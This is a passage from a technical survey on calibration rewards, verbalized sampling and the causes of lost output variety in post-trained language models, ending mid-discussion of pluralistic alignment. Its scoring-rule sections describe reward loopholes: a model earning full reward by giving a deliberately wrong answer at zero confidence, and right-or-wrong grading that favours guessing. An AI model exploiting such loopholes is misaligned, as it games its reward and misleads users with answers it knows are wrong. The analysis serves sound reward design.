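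### Sampling probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean either the probability that it gives an answer, which can be estimated by sampling many responses, or a figure it writes in a response, as in "A, 70% confident". The two can differ. In the earlier example of a hundred indistinguishable questions, A is right for 70. A model that writes "A, 70% confident" every time gives A with probability 1, so its sampling probabilities are badly calibrated, but its stated confidence is exactly right.

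Pretraining favors calibrated sampling probabilities because its loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each answer was correct, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and choosing one of four letters is a narrow test.

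Calibration is harder over longer texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of a model's own writing with its average loss on human writing, which should be equal if the model is calibrated. They gave base models with up to about 70 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs to complete. The models' entropy was too high, and it rose as the texts grew longer and the models continued from their own mistakes. At the rate they measured, a model ten times larger has only about 11% less error on prose, though the error halves on programs. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. Base models are therefore already miscalibrated before later training.

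Most users asking factual questions don't want calibrated sampling. A model that has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability over all 365 days is calibrated, but nearly every date it gives is wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated base models must make errors like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that can state its confidence can instead answer "I don't know", or give a date and label it as a guess.

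### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The same arithmetic applies when a checking program supplies the reward in training.

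They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the prompt states openly. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. Leaving wrong answers at 0 and paying t points for "I don't know" creates the same incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

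Both schemes are per-response rewards that get the model to reveal whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. A user who wants to know whether an answer has a 55% or a 95% chance of being correct needs a finer scale.

### A reward for honest confidence

Let q be the confidence that the model states, and let c be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. A simple reward is

1 − (q − c)²

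The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Stating the true probability is therefore the unique best choice for a given answer, and overstating or understating it adds a penalty equal to the square of the error.

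This reward has a loophole, because it doesn't care which answer the model gives. At q = p the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when the outcome is certain. A model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of zero and earn the full 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

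c − (q − c)²

The expected reward is now p² − (q − p)². Honest confidence (q = p) is still best and gives an expected reward of p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The table shows both rewards for the hundred questions, where A is right for 70, B for 30 and C for none.

| Response to every question | Average of 1 − (q − c)² | Average of c − (q − c)² |
|---|---|---|
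| A, 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A, 70% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| A, 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| B, 30% | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| C, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Some proper scoring rules fail here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

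Stated calibration is consistent with the linearity argument because it doesn't need a mixture of responses. The best policy still gives one response, "A, 70%", every time.

### Evidence on trained confidence

Without training for it, stated confidence is not reliably better than sampling probability. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that, in models trained with RLHF, the stated figures were better calibrated. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Before any further training, the average calibration error was 0.31 for confidence computed from token probabilities and 0.44 for confidence stated in words. (Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.)

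Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. One comparison used a second model trained to judge how likely the first model's answers were to be right.

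| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy that claims to be certain every time gets an error of 0.37. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reduced its error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without it.

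The improvement carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions. An error of 0.21 is half what it was before training but still large, and the second model did nearly as well. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the RLCR model's confidence in each different answer. On unfamiliar datasets the total often exceeded 100%, although only one answer could be right.

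Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding calibration and correctness together harms accuracy. They show that when a model is overconfident, a training step that improves accuracy tends to raise confidence too, which conflicts with the step that would improve calibration. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the optimum and not the path to it. Ma and colleagues' main example is the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, where Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% after RLCR and 40.0% after ordinary GRPO. The loss in accuracy looks smaller across all five of their mathematics benchmarks. When both models had to state their confidence, RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO 57.4%, and RLCR was ahead on three of the five. But RLCR scored lower on each of three programming benchmarks, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

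Their own method, DCPO, uses a reward for correctness that changes only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, and a separate reward that changes only how it writes its confidence. In mathematics, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.13, against 0.14 for RLCR and 0.37 for GRPO, so most of its advantage over RLCR is in accuracy. The target for the stated confidence is partly the share of correct answers in the group of responses to the same question, so DCPO is not a pure per-response method. That share gives a steadier signal than one right or wrong answer.

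DCPO also penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and target instead of its square, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the target is 1 or 0, the expected penalty for stating confidence q is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the model does best by claiming certainty. Using the group's share of correct answers as the target removes this incentive. The flaw seems to have done little harm in practice, because calibration error was still only 0.14 when Ma and colleagues removed the group's share.

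### From one confidence to a list of options

The same approach extends to several answers. Puri and colleagues, whose models gave three diagnoses in one response, also trained a version that attached a confidence to each. One response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward was the number of correct diagnoses minus the average squared error of the three confidences. The calibration error for the whole list was 0.02, compared with 0.13 when the reward was only the number of correct diagnoses.

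It worked less well on questions with one right answer and missing information. The three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. A calibrated list would have left most of the probability for "none of these". The calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained by RLCR to give only one answer.

A stated distribution can be used to produce fair coin flips. Suppose the model writes a probability of heads, q, and software then flips a coin with that bias. The fixed reward −(q − ½)² is maximized only at q = ½, which makes the flips fair. The model writes the same text every time, and the randomness comes from the software.

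For a survey question, the developer doesn't need to know the population's views in advance. If the model states a share qᵢ for each possible answer, the developer can pick a respondent at random and use the reward

−Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 for the answer that the respondent gave and 0 for the others. The expected reward is highest when the stated shares equal the true ones. A per-response reward can therefore specify a distribution over answers, provided that the model writes the distribution down and something else does the sampling.

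### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, apply the idea without any training. Their prompt asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, and the user or a program then draws one according to those probabilities. They trace mode collapse mainly to human raters' preference for familiar text. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but when it is asked for five jokes with probabilities, even its most likely response has to contain five jokes.

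It is less clear that the probabilities add anything to the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for many answers, on questions with many correct answers. The table shows the percentage of answers covered by lists of up to 100.

| Model and place of the instructions | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
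| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

The original method's system prompt, which includes probabilities, did better than the plain system prompt, but for both models a plain request in the user's prompt covered more. A list is enough for someone who wants to read many options. Probabilities matter when the options should occur at different rates, as in a simulated survey, where choosing evenly from the list would make a rare opinion as frequent as a common one.

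### The gap between describing and sampling

The strongest evidence that a model can state a distribution more accurately than it can sample from it comes from Jang and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and tried ten ways of getting it to follow them. In eight, they asked for one draw at a time. In the other two, they asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 examples or as probabilities. The error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, averaged between 0.43 and 0.52 for the single-draw methods and 0.03 for both whole-distribution methods.

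None of the attempts to repair the single draws worked well. The researchers told the model how biased its earlier answers had been, showed it 20 examples in the right proportions, and had it follow an algorithm in which it thinks of a random number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is below 0.7. But its "random" numbers for this task were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. When asked directly for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o said 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it said 37 in 52%.

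These tests make describing a distribution look easier than it usually is, because the prompt already contains the target and the model only has to repeat it. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is more informative. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The usual way to simulate such a poll is to have the model play 100 people with given ages, incomes, party loyalties and other traits, and to collect one answer from each. This method had an average error of 0.46 against the real poll. Asking once for the distribution of the public's answers gave an error of 0.22, and the verbalized sampling prompt gave 0.23.

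Choosing simulated people who matched each poll's actual respondents didn't help, because each simulated person was too predictable. In a smaller test of 100 person-question pairs, 57 pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repetitions, whereas real people who share an age, income and party still disagree. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. This also adds randomness from outside the model.

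A description with an error of 0.22 still assigns more than a fifth of the public to the wrong answers. But even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a lower error than the simulated people, 0.34 compared with 0.49.

Jang and colleagues attribute the gap to the effect of instruction tuning on the model's token probabilities. For the 70–30 target, the difference between the logits of A and B was 6.5 when the prompt didn't mention a distribution and 14.75 when it did, so asking for a mixture made the model favor one option more strongly. Reversing the target to 30–70 switched its answer from always A to always B. The model seems to treat the stated distribution as a clue to which option is right.

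To test this account, they subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's base weights from its instruction-tuned weights and added the difference back to the base model in steps. The sampling error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. More pretraining on other text, mostly code, did not make sampling worse. The gap also appears in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning.

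The linearity argument suggests why models can still describe a distribution. "A 70%, B 30%" is a single correct text, so a model that puts all its probability on one response can still write it. The lists of examples are likewise compositions with the right totals, not 20 independent draws. Across ten lists of 20 for each target, the items came in nearly the same order every time, and for the coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the error for the coin returned to 0.45, and with a list of two it was zero. An application that uses only the first item of each list therefore gets little of the benefit.

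Jang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the GPT-4o test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. The lists were within 0.05 of the target for every model and task, but the single draws missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. These results don't settle whether training can teach a model to make the draws itself.

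### Where the stated numbers come from

The distribution a model writes down may be wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely a given traveler was to fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model was consistent with itself, and its top choices settled after a few repetitions. But models of different sizes from the same Llama family rarely agreed on the five likeliest destinations, and switching between them changed the answers more than rewording the prompt or changing the traveler did. The study didn't compare the answers with real trips, but such different distributions can't all be accurate.

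Rewards can correct such errors only where there are outcomes to score the response against. A developer can check a diagnosis against a patient's record, and estimated shares of survey answers against a poll. If a model offers five stories and writes 20% next to each, no outcome can show whether those numbers are right, so someone has to decide how often each kind of story should appear.

Drawing from a list also limits variety to what is on the list. If a model writes the same five stories in every conversation and each of a thousand users gets one at random, about 200 users will get each story. Longer lists would help, but with a list of 100, the model would write 99 unused stories for every request.

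Stating a distribution inside one response leaves the model's policy as narrow as it was. A user who asks for one story in the ordinary way still gets the model's most likely story, and a training or search program that relies on separate samples still gets near-copies. An answer to a disputed question can include several views and the share of people who hold each, but it can't show how the model treats other users.

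## Whether the training objective or the training data removes variety

After the later stages of training, language models usually give less varied responses than their base models do. The linearity argument and the way reward training concentrates probability both suggest that the objective is the cause. Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the data. Some argue that the people who compare responses prefer familiar text, so even a perfectly learned reward favors typical responses. Others argue that the example responses in supervised fine-tuning are too similar, so a model that imitates them accurately becomes narrow. If the data is the cause, developers could recover variety by collecting different data, without changing the algorithm.

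### A mistaken diagnosis

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published a forum post, "Mysteries of mode collapse", about the odd behavior of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, for example, the model strongly favored 97. Janus blamed RLHF, and so did many readers. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on responses that people rated highly and hadn't used RLHF.

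*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two trained models. One possible reason, according to the post, is that RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

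Readers objected to next-token entropy as a measure of variety because a model can have many ways to word the next sentence and still end every story the same way. OpenAI had once trained a model to write positive text, and its stories all ended at wedding parties. Such a model could still have normal next-token entropy. The post's author had also tried comparing whole responses, but the software they used reported large differences between similar ones.

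According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference on instruction following. So by the end of 2023 there was evidence that reward training could reduce variety but didn't always, and that fine-tuning without a reward could reduce it too.

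### Raters who prefer familiar text

The most developed account of how preference data could cause mode collapse comes from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy. They start from psychological findings that people tend to like familiar things more and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater who reads two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one.

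To model this habit, they split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_ref is the base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. The full model has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses. Raters care only about quality if α is zero, and give extra credit to typical text if it is positive.

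Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its relative typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

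They also checked how often five smaller base models gave a higher probability to the preferred response in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The pattern also appeared in the one dataset judged by GPT-4 instead of people, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

The estimates show that raters favor text to which base models assign high probability, but they don't show that this preference is always a mistake. One of two equally correct responses can be better organized or easier to follow, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Part of α could therefore reflect quality that the correctness rating doesn't measure. The agreement rates are even weaker evidence because they don't control for quality at all.

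### How a small bias sharpens the distribution

Substituting the two-part reward into the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. A power above 1 sharpens the distribution, as lowering the temperature does.

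In the earlier three-answer example, the optimum without any bias gives A 62.5% of the probability on correct answers and B the other 37.5%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and A's share rises to 97%.

The strongest version of the data view rests on typicality bias. The KL penalty helps preserve variety among responses with exactly equal rewards, but typicality bias breaks these ties in favor of whatever the model already preferred. Better reward models wouldn't help, because they would learn the bias more accurately, and neither would hiring more raters if they all share it. The effect should be greatest in creative writing, where many responses are about equally good.

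The size of the effect is less certain than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of n tokens, a reward based on the average gives

γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

If A and B are each 100 tokens long, γ at β = 0.1 is only 1.06, and A's share rises from 62.5% to about 63%. For γ to reach 6.7, β would have to be 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. The bias could therefore still matter for long responses, but only where the penalty is weak.

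The formula also makes it hard to attribute the loss of variety to the data alone, because it divides the bias α by β, which is part of the objective. Under the objective that Xiao and colleagues proposed, expected reward plus entropy with a weight of 1, the same biased reward would make the probabilities of equally good responses proportional to π_ref^α. With α = 0.57 for whole responses, A's share of the correct answers would be 57%, a more even split than the reference model's. The same raters' choices can therefore narrow or widen the distribution, depending on the training objective.

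Successive versions of one model provide mixed evidence for this account. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity in Tulu 3 70B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. But a major part of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

### Measuring how varied responses are

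The most detailed comparison of training stages is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured variety in four ways, because responses can differ in wording, content or claims.

Their main measure is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, produces the embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses, so 16 identical responses score 0.

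The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different responses. One puts them in a 16-by-16 table, divides every entry by 16 and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. If all the responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If eight responses tell one story and eight tell another, unrelated story, two eigenvalues are ½ and the score is 2. Sixteen unrelated responses score 16. Since both measures use the same cosines, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

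The third measure counts distinct sequences of words, adjusted for the amount of text. The fourth uses a classifier that judges whether one response implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 when responses imply each other, 1 when they are neutral and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

Different measures of variety can give opposite results. On a set of story prompts, one fully trained model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 for its base model. But embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The trained model wrote more similar stories in more varied language, though the stories still differed in their details, since the contradiction measure stayed above 1.

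### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The tasks covered summarization, programming, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions on which people's values differ. All the versions descend from one base model by three routes:

- The Think models learned to reason at length before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
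- The Instruct models answer directly. They started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by their own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general set of prompts.

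The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On both of the longer routes, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety, although it uses no reward. Reinforcement learning seems to remove very little by comparison, even though Olmo 3's version has no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data shapes the collapse. Two teachers that respond in similar ways supply a narrow set of responses, and a model that imitates them well will produce a narrow set too. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to draw examples from many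 different models.

The results of Karouzos and colleagues support a more limited claim about data than the one in their abstract. Think and Instruct trained on different data but ended with nearly the same variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that data composition seems to affect when and how abruptly variety disappears, but not how much is left at the end. They suggest that raising the final level may require changing the algorithm.

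The comparison between Think and Instruct also doesn't isolate the effect of data. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and it reduced that loss to 38%. Either the broader data or retraining a collapsed model on a different format may have caused this recovery. The study included no version of Olmo 3 trained on the Instruct examples alone.

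The table also cannot fully separate the effect of data from the effect of rewards, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed DeepSeek-R1's responses, Olmo 3 would become narrower by imitating them, and this would appear in the table as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. Such indirect effects could be common, now that several developers distil reward-trained specialist models into their final models.

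### Why 93% may overstate what reward training preserves

The RL-Zero figure is an average over all 15 tasks, but each run rewarded only some kinds of prompt. On stories, these models kept about 100% of the base model's variety, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training had apparently barely changed their story writing, so there was little reason for variety to fall.

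The RL-Zero models' accuracy changed little even on a task close to the rewarded ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, while Think solved 93% and Instruct 80%. It is therefore hard to tell whether reward training preserves variety or these runs were too weak to remove it. A fair comparison would match the models on quality.

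Averages over tasks and runs also hide some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the run with general rewards kept only 49% of the base model's variety, and one of the runs on code kept 56%. A longer run on code kept 98%, so more training didn't always mean less variety. The run that rewarded instruction following kept 99% on average, but its variety doubled on one programming task, which raised the average.

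Another explanation for the small effects of reinforcement learning on Think and Instruct is that it came last, when most of the variety had already gone. Where some remained, the reward could still have a strong effect. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss from any single stage other than supervised fine-tuning. A program checked those answers, so raters' tastes could not have caused the loss directly.

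Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning made Think's answers similar. They made the Think models skip the reasoning, and report that variety did not recover. That holds for most tasks, but summarization is a clear exception in their detailed results. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on two sets of news articles. The summaries got much worse on at least one of the news sets, so some of the recovered variety may have come from errors.

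### Removed errors and real narrowing

A base model's responses can be varied partly because many of them are wrong in different ways, so training can reduce variety just by removing errors. To separate this loss from a narrowing of the correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance between responses on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among correct ones only. If the distance falls by 0.10 among all responses and by 0.08 among correct ones, they count 80% of the loss as real narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

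| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Shypula and colleagues were therefore right that ignoring quality exaggerates the loss of variety, but quality doesn't explain all of it. The shares are rough because the distance between correct responses can be measured only on prompts where a model gives at least two. The base model's figures may therefore come from a different and easier set of prompts than the trained models'.

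The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers, here 16, and taking the most frequent. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve there, so a better comparison is between two models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7 points to Think's accuracy and 15 to that of the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

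Similar answers can also make voting harmful. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer lowered accuracy for every model, because that answer was often the misconception.

### Models that are too varied

Comparing a trained model with its base model assumes that the base model has the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead. They use the collision probability, Σ p(y)², the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. Their collision ratio, R, divides the model's collision probability by that of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the population. A ratio above 1 means it repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion.

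Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, so two random people agree 58% of the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, and the ratio of its agreement rate to the human rate is 1.41. A model that answers yes 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.86. Both models' probabilities are off by 20 percentage points, but in opposite directions. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model matches the human split, since a model that answers yes 30% of the time also has a ratio of 1.

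Skobelev and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards either error. Let p be the target distribution and b the average error in the model's probabilities, over many repetitions of the training with different samples. The expected collision probability then exceeds the target's by

variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one repetition to the next. The variance and the squared error can only add to how often the model gives the same response. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common responses, and it can then outweigh the other two. In the example, the squared errors add 0.08 for both models, but the last term is +0.16 for the 90% model and −0.16 for the 50% model.

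The gap between the collision probabilities of the target distribution p and the model's distribution q is provably at most the square root of D(p ‖ q). Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so a model that learns the target closely enough must have about the right amount of variety.

To test this on human data, they fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. Qwen3.5-2B got worse after training on only a few examples, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2. But after about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

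For programming problems, the measure was similarity of structure, because exact matches between programs are rare. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. The ratios across the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on people's solutions moved all four towards 1. The Qwen models' extra variety may partly reflect faulty code, because the human programs had all passed the problems' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

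These results fit the earlier argument that imitation targets the distribution in its data, and they count against the claim that models inevitably lose variety after pretraining. They don't show that more data of any kind helps. The survey answers came from thousands of people in their true proportions, whereas the Think models became narrower after learning from millions of examples by two teachers.

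### Which results each explanation predicts

The two versions of the data view, narrow examples and biased preferences, make different predictions. Narrow examples explain the large losses of variety during supervised fine-tuning in both Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Neither a fixed reward nor biased preferences can directly explain those losses, because supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and comes before the model learns from preferences. Narrow examples also explain the collapse of text-davinci-002, if the highly rated responses it imitated were too similar.

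GX-Chen and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models on rewards computed by a program, and the models still lost variety. Raters' taste is not a good explanation for this loss, but explanations based on the objective and the training algorithm predict it. Those explanations also suggest that RL-Zero should lose variety on the prompts it was rewarded for, though the evidence there is unclear because the runs improved accuracy so little.

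Instruct's loss of 23 points during DPO fits either explanation. Unequal rewards and a weak penalty would concentrate the model's probability on fewer responses, and so would preference data that favor typical text. Typicality bias would favor responses that were already most likely under the base model, whereas unequal rewards would favor the highest-scoring responses, even if the base model seldom produced them.

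Researchers could test the effect of raters' bias toward typical text directly by subtracting the estimated typicality term from the reward and training again with the same β. If the bias is the main cause of the lost variety, most of the variety should return. If it is a minor cause, the remaining differences in reward should still reduce variety about as much as before. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work.

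Testing the effect of examples requires a cleaner version of the Olmo 3 comparison. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a base model on responses from two teachers and another copy on responses to the same prompts from many people or models. Some of the teachers should have had no reward training, to show whether narrowness passes from teacher to student. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the objective, the developer could train two more copies of the base model on the same preference pairs, one to imitate the preferred responses and the other with DPO. All the comparisons should use models of equal quality and count only good responses to the kinds of prompt that training covered. Otherwise, a model could appear to keep its variety just because it learned less.

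## Covering many viewpoints: one balanced answer or a spread of answers

A model can show the range of people's views on a disputed question without varying its responses. If it writes the same two-sided answer every time, every user reads both sides, even though the measured variety across responses is zero. Whether reward training harms viewpoint coverage therefore depends on whether someone wants coverage within each response or across responses.

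### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic response (named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable) presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a view, a value or a group's perspective when the prompt asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

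A per-response reward can target Overton pluralism, because a judge can read one response and count the views in it. It can also target steerable pluralism if the prompt specifies the desired view, since r(x, y) depends on the prompt x. But distributional pluralism is a property of many responses to the same prompt, so the linearity argument fully applies to it.

### A question that divides people 60 to 40

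Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to close its main street to cars and 40% want to keep it open. A hundred residents, divided in the same proportions, ask a model what the city should do. The table compares three policies the model could follow.

| | Always the majority view | One view, drawn 60–40 | Both views every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who read only the majority's case | 100 | 60 | 0 |
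| Users who read only the minority's case | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Users who read a case for their own view | 60 | 52 | 100 |
| Chance that two users read different cases | 0% | 48% | 0% |

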